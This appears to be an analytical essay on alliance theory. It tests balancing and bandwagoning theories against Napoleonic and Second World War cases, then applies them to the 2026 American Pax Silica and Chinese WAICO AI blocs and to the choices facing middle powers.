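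Whiteneck uses a game to explain why the same states fought France in some years and not in others. A power such as Austria decides whether to join a coalition, while France decides whether to offer a reward or threaten punishment. Each ranks the four outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). France does better by threatening, whatever Austria does. Faced with that threat and without active British help, Austria ranks staying out 2 and joining 1, so it stays out. If Britain provides money and troops, Austria ranks staying out 1 and joining 4, so it joins. Austria opposes French domination in both cases, but its choice depends on British help. Whiteneck chose the rankings to match his reading of the history, so the game illustrates his argument rather than testing it.

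### Italy and Hungary join Germany

Benito Mussolini wanted to make the Mediterranean an "Italian lake", which Britain and France would not accept. In 1936 Hitler told Mussolini's foreign minister that any change in the Mediterranean balance must favour Italy. Mussolini announced a Rome–Berlin "axis" that November and signed a military alliance in May 1939.

Italy stayed out of the war in September 1939 and attacked France only in June 1940, when France was close to collapse. Italy gained a small strip of French territory. By 1943 it had lost its African empire, and that summer the king dismissed Mussolini. German troops occupied much of the country when the new government made peace with the Allies.

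Waltz had argued that states are safer on the weaker side. Schweller replies that Italy was defeated because American entry into the war left it on the weaker side, not because it had joined the stronger one. He is right about the outcome, but Italy's alignment does not clearly show a state joining the stronger side. Germany had been rearming openly for only a year and a half when the Axis began, so Mussolini was betting on which side would be stronger later.

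Hungary had a more definite grievance, because the Treaty of Trianon (1920) had given much of its territory to its neighbours. It was too weak to take any of it back alone. Savic and Shirkey report in *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security* that in 1938 Hungary had enough ammunition for two days of fighting. That August Hitler offered Hungary's leaders Slovakia if they helped him attack Czechoslovakia, and warned them that anyone who wanted a seat at the table had to "help in the kitchen". They refused, partly because they expected France to defend Czechoslovakia and Britain to win a long war.

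At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France let Germany take Czechoslovakia's border regions. Hungary received southern parts of Czechoslovakia in November, joined Germany's Anti-Comintern Pact early in 1939 and occupied the Carpatho-Ukraine, at Czechoslovakia's eastern end, in March. Hungary still did not do everything Germany asked. It refused to join the attack on Poland or let Germany use its railways for it, and it let at least 70,000 Poles escape through its territory.

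Hungary gained northern Transylvania from Romania in 1940 and part of Yugoslavia in 1941, then joined the invasion of the Soviet Union. Germany occupied Hungary in March 1944, and German and Hungarian officials deported more than 400,000 Jews, most of them to their deaths at Auschwitz. After the war, Hungary was left with its 1937 borders, minus a few villages.

### How Napoleon and Hitler lost their followers

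Schweller doubts that the coalitions that defeated Napoleon and Hitler would have formed if the two men had left their partners and neutral states alone. Spain was Napoleon's ally until he seized its throne in 1808. Russia was formally his ally until shortly before he invaded it. Prussia and Austria sent troops for that invasion and turned on him the following year. By February 1814 the allies had twice as many soldiers as France. By 1941 Hitler dominated Europe, and the Soviet Union was supplying him with grain and oil. He invaded the Soviet Union that June and declared war on the United States in December.

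Schweller quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who wrote that the United States and the Soviet Union "asked only to be left alone". Taylor exaggerated about the United States, which had been arming Britain for months and whose navy was already clashing with German submarines. The argument is stronger for the Soviet Union and for Napoleon's partners. It counts against the idea that great powers unite against a dominant state simply because it is strong, but not against Walt's theory.

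The same history supports Waltz's warning that a victor may turn on its helpers. Alexander and Stalin both gained much from their bargains, then had to fight an invader who had grown stronger in the meantime.

### Four ways of joining and four kinds of state

Schweller divides bandwagoning into four kinds. In "jackal" bandwagoning, a lesser power follows a strong expansionist state for a share of the spoils, as Hungary did. Sometimes the leader needs no military help and rewards the jackal just for staying out of a rival coalition. In "piling on", a state joins the winning side when the war is already decided. For example, Turkey declared war on Germany in February 1945 because the Allies would not otherwise invite it to the conference that founded the United Nations.

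In "wave of the future" bandwagoning, a government joins a side that seems certain to win. Schweller thinks the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, won over more states than Soviet military pressure did. "Domino" bandwagoning, the chain reaction that Eisenhower feared, can also be peaceful. Schweller's example is the 1993 accord between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, after which Jordan, Syria and Lebanon were reportedly seeking their own agreements with Israel. Jordan signed a treaty in 1994, but Israel's talks with Syria and Lebanon failed.

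These kinds overlap. Germany's victories in May 1940 persuaded many Japanese that it would win, and also made it easier for Japan to take French and Dutch colonies it wanted. Some of Schweller's examples also don't fit his statement that every kind involves the prospect of gain. By his own account, Turkey acted under Allied coercion and China joined the First World War for protection from Japan and Russia. He also treats Portugal and Savoy's desertion of Louis XIV in 1703 as piling on, although the war's outcome was still open and the fighting lasted another decade.

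Schweller's theory, balance of interests, starts from two quantities. The first, x, is the cost a state would pay to gain more, and the second, y, is the cost it would pay to keep what it has. He distinguishes four kinds of state:

| Kind of state | x (to gain more) | y (to keep what it has) | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | Low | High | Balances, or passes the buck if others seem willing to balance |
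| Lamb | Low | Low | Appeases, follows a winner or keeps its distance |
| Jackal | Very high | High | Follows a stronger state for a share of the gains |
| Wolf | Very high | Much lower than x | Expands at great risk |

A state's interest is x − y, where x is how much it wants to acquire and y is how much it has to protect. A state with x = 2 and y = 8 scores −6. It has far more to protect than it wants to acquire, so it is a lion. A state with x = 9 and y = 7 scores 2. It wants change but also has a lot to lose, so it is a jackal. For the international system as a whole, Schweller expects stability when the status-quo states are much stronger than the revisionists, and change when the revisionists are stronger.

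Subtracting y from x loses information that matters to the typology. A state with x = 1 and y = 2 scores −1, and so does a state with x = 9 and y = 10. The first, a lamb, will sacrifice little either to defend itself or to expand. The second would fight hard to defend itself and almost as hard to expand, and it fits none of the four descriptions. Plotting x and y on separate axes would distinguish the two. But x and y would still measure only willingness, not capability, and Schweller also calls lambs weak.

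### Can anyone know x and y in advance?

Calling a state a jackal because it joined a conqueror does not explain why it joined. An analyst needs evidence from before it joined, such as territorial claims, military plans or what leaders said in private. Such evidence exists for Hungary, whose governments had demanded the return of lost land for years. However, an analyst could not have predicted from these claims when Hungary would act. It wanted roughly the same territory in August and November 1938, but by November it had seen that Britain and France would not fight for Czechoslovakia.

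Poland is harder to classify. It mainly wanted to keep what it had, but also claimed a small area of Czechoslovakia around the city of Těšín. According to Savic and Shirkey, a Polish official told the British during the Munich crisis that Poland would fight beside Britain and France if they resisted Germany, and would otherwise annex the area. Poland did annex it. With the same x and y, Poland was ready either to balance against Germany or to take a share of the spoils, depending on what Britain and France did.

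Other states can also change x and y. Romania wanted to preserve its borders for most of the 1930s, and Schweller calls it a lamb. In 1940 the Soviet Union, Hungary and Bulgaria took land from it. Savic and Shirkey argue that these losses turned it into a revisionist state. It joined the Axis that November to win territory back, and later sent more troops to the Eastern Front than any of Germany's other allies.

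Schweller's theory is little help in predicting such changes, because it starts with a state's aims and does not explain where they come from. In *Why Are Revisionist States Revisionist?*, Rynning and Ringsmose similarly argue that modern realists poorly understand what causes change, because they tend to assume either that all states are satisfied or that all are revisionist.

### Hiding, delay and the choices of small states

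In *Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory* (1994), the historian Paul Schroeder examined about 300 years of European politics and found that threatened states often neither balanced nor bandwagoned. Some hid by staying neutral or doing nothing, hoping the danger would pass. Others tried to "transcend" the conflict by settling it through law or a shared institution. In 1785 some of the smallest German states, unable to stop Austria or Prussia by force, appealed to international law and tried to form a union of their own.

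Critics who defended neo-realism, the branch of realism that Waltz founded, accepted much of this evidence. In *History vs. Neo-realism* (Elman, Elman and Schroeder 1995), Colin and Miriam Elman agreed that Schroeder had shown that states do not, in the aggregate, balance, and they called this a real problem for Waltz. But they argued that hiding and joining the stronger side for territory could both be rational for a self-interested state under anarchy, and so were compatible with neo-realism more broadly. Schroeder replied that a theory this accommodating was "the night in which all cows are black". His reply is persuasive about forecasting, because a government needs to know whether its neighbours will fight, hide or join, and it does not help to hear that any of these could be rational.

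Robert Kaufman's *To Balance or to Bandwagon?* (1992) challenged Walt's balance-of-threat theory with a case that seemed to suit it. Hitler led a powerful, dissatisfied state and gave ample warning of his aims, so the theory should have predicted early resistance. Instead, Britain and France appeased him and rearmed slowly. Kaufman blamed democratic politics, which he thought delays and weakens balancing. Walt replied that Hitler's intentions were ambiguous before Munich and that the democracies responded vigorously after March 1939, when Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands. Schweller finds Walt's reply convincing.

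Walt's reply fits the period after March 1939 better than the years before. Savic and Shirkey find that Poland, Yugoslavia, Romania and Hungary all understood Hitler's aggressive aims fairly well. In June 1938 the Polish foreign minister, Józef Beck, already feared that Germany would try to annex Gdańsk, the Polish Corridor and Upper Silesia. The four governments became less willing to resist mainly because they doubted that Britain and France would. Britain and France had reasons to delay besides uncertainty about Hitler. British leaders, for instance, expected rearmament to improve their position within a few years.

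Democracy itself is also a doubtful cause. In *The Political Economy of Alignment*, Narizny finds that Britain's parties consistently took opposing positions on alignments with the European great powers before both world wars. He traces these differences to the economic interests of each party's supporters. If he is right, the outcome depended on which party governed, not only on how slowly a democracy makes decisions.

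Eric Labs's *Do Weak States Bandwagon?* (1992) reached almost the opposite conclusion to Schweller's, ranking bandwagoning last among weak states' choices. Labs pointed out that even a very small state can join a balancing coalition and either fight or leave most of the effort to its allies. Schweller objects that Labs counted only giving in to threats as bandwagoning and, as Labs admitted, set aside states that joined the stronger side to share in its conquests. Labs also studied small states that wanted to keep what they had. His ranking may be right for those states, but it cannot be applied to a small state with claims on its neighbours, such as Hungary.

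### What selected episodes can show about frequency

Schweller chose his episodes because they contained bandwagoning for gain. They show that both great and small powers do this, and that Walt's count would miss some cases. But they cannot support Schweller's claim that it is more common than Walt and Waltz suggest, because he did not also collect cases in which states turned down such offers. Brandenburg, for example, sided with the Dutch in 1672 even though Louis XIV had courted it too.

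Estimating how often states join the stronger side would require listing every state that had a real choice in a given period, including those that stayed neutral, and deciding beforehand how to classify each response. The total would also depend on whether Italy's axis with Germany in 1936, its alliance in 1939 and its attack in 1940 count as one decision or three. Levy and Thompson's counts over five centuries come closer to this standard, but they cover coalitions of great powers and so omit Bavaria and Hungary. Schweller's cases are better evidence of which offers may tempt smaller states than of how often those states will accept.

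## The American and Chinese AI blocs of 2026

The United States and China are both trying to attract other governments with chips, investment and AI models, and each now leads a group of states. These groups provide a current test of the alliance theories, but an early one, since the older group dates only from December 2025.

### Pax Silica and WAICO

Pax Silica is a US-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from critical minerals and energy to chips and data centres. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, lists seven founding signatories: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF counted 25 signatories in August 2026, while Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) counted 24 in September. By late 2026, 26 countries and the European Union had signed.

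The EU joined Pax Silica on 25 June, after initial opposition from France. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as a contribution to Europe's own "tech sovereignty".

China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July. Its 29 founding members, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Eight more countries joined shortly afterwards (SESEC, *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*). WAICO is open to any state and promises developing countries training, joint research and help with open-source AI. On 9 November, China's foreign ministry put the membership at 38, and China had become the first member to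 ratify the agreement (Cao and Sun, *Foreign Ministry Welcomes More Countries to Join the World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026).

Most of Pax Silica's members are allies or close partners of the United States. WAICO includes American adversaries such as Russia, Iran and Cuba, but also Brazil, South Africa and Malaysia, which work with both the United States and China. Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both groups.

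### Washington's objection to joining both

*US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*, a Reuters story of 14 August carried by the Jerusalem Post, described a draft State Department letter to the 35 governments that had signed a US "AI Opportunity Statement" in June. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the draft said. It called signing Pax Silica a commitment that a government could not combine with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft was undated, and Reuters could not find out when the department meant to send it.

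*Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Allen Alekeyev, 2026), an opinion article in the Astana Times, reports that the department had still not sent the letter by 9 November. The department had already made the same point in public. *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (Chan and Tang, 2026) quotes its October statement that it could not trust a Pax Silica partner that was also "substantively engaging" in rival initiatives. The word "substantively" leaves room to tolerate a member that joins WAICO but does little there. Kazakhstan was still a Pax Silica signatory in late 2026, so the United States had not enforced the rule it announced.

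The United States may be able to penalise such members without expelling them, by leaving them out of further agreements. On 15 November it signed one, the San Francisco Declaration, with Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories plan to protect sensitive technology and infrastructure together and to set up five working groups. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to follow. Kazakhstan was not among the first ten signatories, but neither were most other Pax Silica members, so its absence does not show that Washington kept it out.

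### The June 2026 cut-off

In early summer Anthropic extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, until the government lifted the order. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment article, add that the government also barred OpenAI from publicly releasing GPT-5.6 and later lifted that restriction too.

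The order is a useful test because it changed what other governments knew about American intentions while the American lead stayed the same. Waltz's theory gives no reason for alignments to shift after the order, but Walt's does if governments came to see their dependence on the United States as a danger. Walt does not list dependence on a supplier among his four sources of threat. The closest is offensive capability, since a state that can switch off another country's hospital or banking software can do serious harm without an army.

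Walt's conditions for a supplier to gain influence over its clients fit frontier AI better than they fit Cold War weapons. The United States can expand or restrict access at will, and its allies depend on its models and chips more than it depends on their business. It does not quite have a monopoly, because Chinese companies release capable models that anyone can download.

Governments did not visibly turn away from the United States. The EU and Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration in the same month as the order, and no signatory is known to have withdrawn since. Some governments are building alternatives, but most started before June. Japan is backing Noetra, a consortium that develops models for robots and factories, and South Korea is funding several domestic model developers. In July the European Commission invited bids for up to seven large AI computing centres, with up to €10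 billion in public money. Brookings notes that the EU's public commitment had shrunk since it announced the programme in February 2025, which suggests that its fear of dependence had not risen sharply.

Six months is a short time to judge, since governments need years to build computing capacity and the restrictions did not last. The muted response fits Wohlforth's view that states rarely oppose a leader that is too far ahead. It also fits Walt's theory if Japan and the European governments consider China the greater threat. A government that moved important public services off American models and cited the June order as the reason would be stronger evidence of balancing.

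### Five states under three theories

Japan, Kazakhstan, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and France have responded to the two powers in different ways. The table classifies each response, taking the United States as the strongest power in AI.

| State | Position in late 2026 | Waltz | Walt | Schweller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Founding signatory of Pax Silica | Bandwagoning | Balancing, if China is the main threat | Satisfied state joining the defenders of the existing order |
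| Kazakhstan | In both groupings | Hedging | Hedging | Seeks gains from both sides |
| Indonesia | In WAICO, but wants to join both | Balancing at most weakly | Balancing if it fears the United States, bandwagoning if it fears China | Seeks gains without betting on a winner |
| Saudi Arabia | In neither, but deals with both sides | Hedging | Hedging | Seeks gains from both sides |
| France | Covered by the EU's signature, and developing its own models | Partial internal balancing | Internal balancing, if it sees dependence on the United States as a threat | Satisfied state protecting its independence |

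Whether Japan balanced or bandwagoned depends on the definition. By Waltz's definition, it bandwagoned, because it joined the stronger side. American companies attracted about $286 billion in private AI investment in 2025, more than 23 times the Chinese figure of $12.4 billion, although the Chinese figure leaves out much state funding. Walt's definition depends on whom Japan fears. China is nearer, and it has used its near-monopoly on critical minerals to retaliate against American tariffs. If Japan joined the American bloc mainly to protect itself from China, it was balancing.

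Waltz's label for joining the United States can also depend on the technology. China installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and is arguably the strongest power in robotics, so joining the United States in that field would be balancing by his definition too. Japan had also been an American ally for more than 70 years when it signed, so its choice is weak evidence of how AI affects alignments.

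The motives of the other four are mixed. Mari Pangestu, vice chair of Indonesia's National Economic Council, told reporters that Indonesia should be able to belong to both groupings "and choose the best system". Chan and Tang report that the Saudi company Humain has built a platform on a Chinese open model, while Saudi Arabia also has a deal with the American chipmaker Nvidia. Neither government has shown much sign of wanting to limit American power, so Indonesia's membership of WAICO is hard to describe as balancing.

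France comes closest to opposing dependence on the United States. Its leading AI company, Mistral, released a model in October that outperforms some advanced Chinese ones. But Mistral relies increasingly on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft's money and customers, which limits how much independence it can give France.

### Why a signature is weak evidence

A military alliance commits a government to risk war, and it often involves bases, troops and joint planning. Bavaria, for instance, had to supply Napoleon with troops. Pax Silica is non-binding, and its members have committed little to it so far. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent. WAICO rests on a formal agreement, but most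 of its work has not begun. A government can therefore join either without having chosen a side.

What a government buys and builds is better evidence of its alignment than the diplomatic agreements it signs. Kazakhstan is hedging between the two blocs in its diplomacy and its spending. In June its minister for AI signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington, and three weeks later he was in Shanghai for the founding of WAICO. The government has also agreed a data-centre investment deal worth up to $10 billion that involves Nvidia. It developed its national language model with the Chinese company 01.AI, and it gives teachers access to OpenAI's products. Chinese direct investment in the country reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025.

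*Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (Haidar, 2026) explains why being forced to choose between the United States and China would hurt Kazakhstan. The United States can provide advanced technology and wants the country's minerals, while China is a neighbour and one of Kazakhstan's main trading partners. Zamir Karazhanov, a Kazakh political scientist whom Haidar interviewed, thinks Kazakhstan is unlikely to give up cooperation with China on AI.

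The Philippines has taken on a more visible burden for Pax Silica by agreeing to develop an industrial hub at New Clark City roughly the size of 3,000 football fields. More than 70 organisations have formed a network to oppose it, and tens of thousands of people have protested. Opponents say it would strain water and electricity supplies and displace hundreds of Indigenous people. If the government builds the hub anyway, that will be better evidence of its alignment than its signature was. If it backs down, the reason will be domestic politics, which Waltz's and Walt's theories mostly leave out.

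### What middle powers could do

Brookings recommends "modular sovereignty", in which middle powers build independent capacity in the parts of AI that matter most to them and rely on others for the rest. Europe, Japan and South Korea would share the cost of large training runs, computing centres and datasets, while each kept control of how it used the results. They would concentrate on industrial AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, where buyers care about legal control and reliability as well as price. Governments would agree to buy from one another's suppliers, which would guarantee those companies customers.

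This is a limited form of balancing, mostly internal, and it would reduce dependence on both superpowers. The main objection is that it would leave the most important dependence, on American chips, in place. Noetra's planned computing cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so Washington could still restrict it. The plan would also cost several hundred billion dollars, while Brookings estimates that European and national programmes could plausibly supply tens of billions. Each government has a reason to let the others pay, as in any balancing coalition. The United States might also object. Brookings notes that the draft letter never named China, and that its ban on "duplicative" initiatives could cover a middle-power project unrelated to Beijing.

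Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the best strategy depends on how fast frontier AI improves and how far the best systems are ahead of open-source or other cheap alternatives. Fast or slow progress and a large or small gap give four possible worlds, which they call Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large, so the United States has the means and the motive to restrict its best models. A middle power then needs something that Washington cannot easily do without, such as a key position in the chip supply chain. If the gap is small, losing access to the best model matters less because a government can switch to a cheaper one.

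The Carnegie article is therefore a guide to hedging under uncertainty, with leverage over the supply chain as the safest investment. But a government has to choose before it knows which world it is in, and such leverage takes a long time to acquire. Taiwan's position in chips goes back to investments in the early 1980s. Brookings also warns that Europe, Japan and South Korea would invite the confrontation they want to avoid if they treated their chipmaking equipment and memory chips as instruments of pressure. The two recommendations are compatible if the leverage works as a deterrent without anyone mentioning it, which it may not.

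Another proposal is for middle powers to help the United States and ask for guaranteed access in return. They could offer minerals, electricity for data centres, investment or cooperation on export controls. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy, whom Chan and Tang cite, argue that countries such as Britain and Germany may need to align with the United States to get data centres and chips from American companies. This is bandwagoning in Waltz's terms and joining for gain in Schweller's, although the gain is mainly insurance against losing access.

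The main objection is that nobody can enforce the guarantee. In June, Washington cut off partner countries within two weeks after they gained access to Mythos. Waltz's warning about helping a stronger state also applies, because a partner that has handed over its minerals or data has less left to bargain with. The bargain is safer for a partner that can stop supplying something the United States will keep needing.

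Countries in neither bloc can also play the two against each other. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, calls them "swing countries" and argues that they gain power because Beijing has to court them to build a coalition, while Washington already has a network of allies. They hedge to get better terms from both, much as Egypt took arms from the Soviet Union and later turned to the United States.

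A swing country has influence only as long as both superpowers tolerate it, and Washington has said that it will not tolerate it. A country also needs something scarce to offer to count as a swing country. Kazakhstan has minerals and cheap electricity, but if other countries can supply them as well, neither superpower has to offer much for Kazakhstan's support.

### Does one member bring another?

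A domino effect in AI has a plausible mechanism that Eisenhower's version lacked. If a group of states shares technical standards, chips and software, each new member gives the others another market, which makes joining more valuable. *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (IANS, 2026) describes Pax Pass, under which the United States plans to verify high-value AI cargo and speed it through customs, starting in Panama. This clearance could be worth much more to an exporter if 30 countries recognised it than if only Panama did.

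An example with invented numbers shows when this would start a chain of countries joining. Suppose a country values the direct benefits of joining at 2, and each existing member adds another 0.1. If joining means giving up benefits worth 5 from the rival grouping, the country joins once there are more than 30 members. With 25 members it stays out, but if six more countries join, it does too, which makes joining slightly more attractive to the next country. The chain continues only while some country outside is close to its threshold.

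Cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken this effect. A government outside a grouping can still use good models, so each new member might add only 0.05 to the value of joining. The threshold then rises from 30 members to 60. Open models also make it easier to leave, because a government can keep using a model it has downloaded after a quarrel with the country that made it. But large-scale use still requires chips, and in July Beijing was considering restricting overseas access to some of its leading models.

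Pax Silica grew from seven signatories to 27 in about a year, and WAICO from 29 members to 38 in under four months. But almost all of WAICO's growth came in the first weeks, whereas a chain reaction should continue or speed up as membership rises. The EU and Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration on the day of a summit in Washington, which suggests that invitations and diplomatic calendars explain some of the timing. In both groupings, many members also joined the power they were already closest to. So far, no state is known to have left one grouping for the other, the kind of switch that Cold War officials feared.

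Southeast Asia is the most likely place for a regional chain. Laos, Cambodia, Myanmar, Indonesia and Malaysia signed the WAICO agreement in July, and Vietnam and Brunei followed soon afterwards. Their neighbours' choice may have influenced them, but the gap was so short that they may just have needed longer to complete the paperwork. The Philippines and Singapore chose Pax Silica instead, which weakens the evidence for a chain.

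Singapore said in October that it was considering joining WAICO as well, then signed the San Francisco Declaration in November. If it joined WAICO and the United States did nothing, other Pax Silica members would learn that they could ignore Washington's warning, and several might join too. They would be hedging, however, since none would have to leave the American side.
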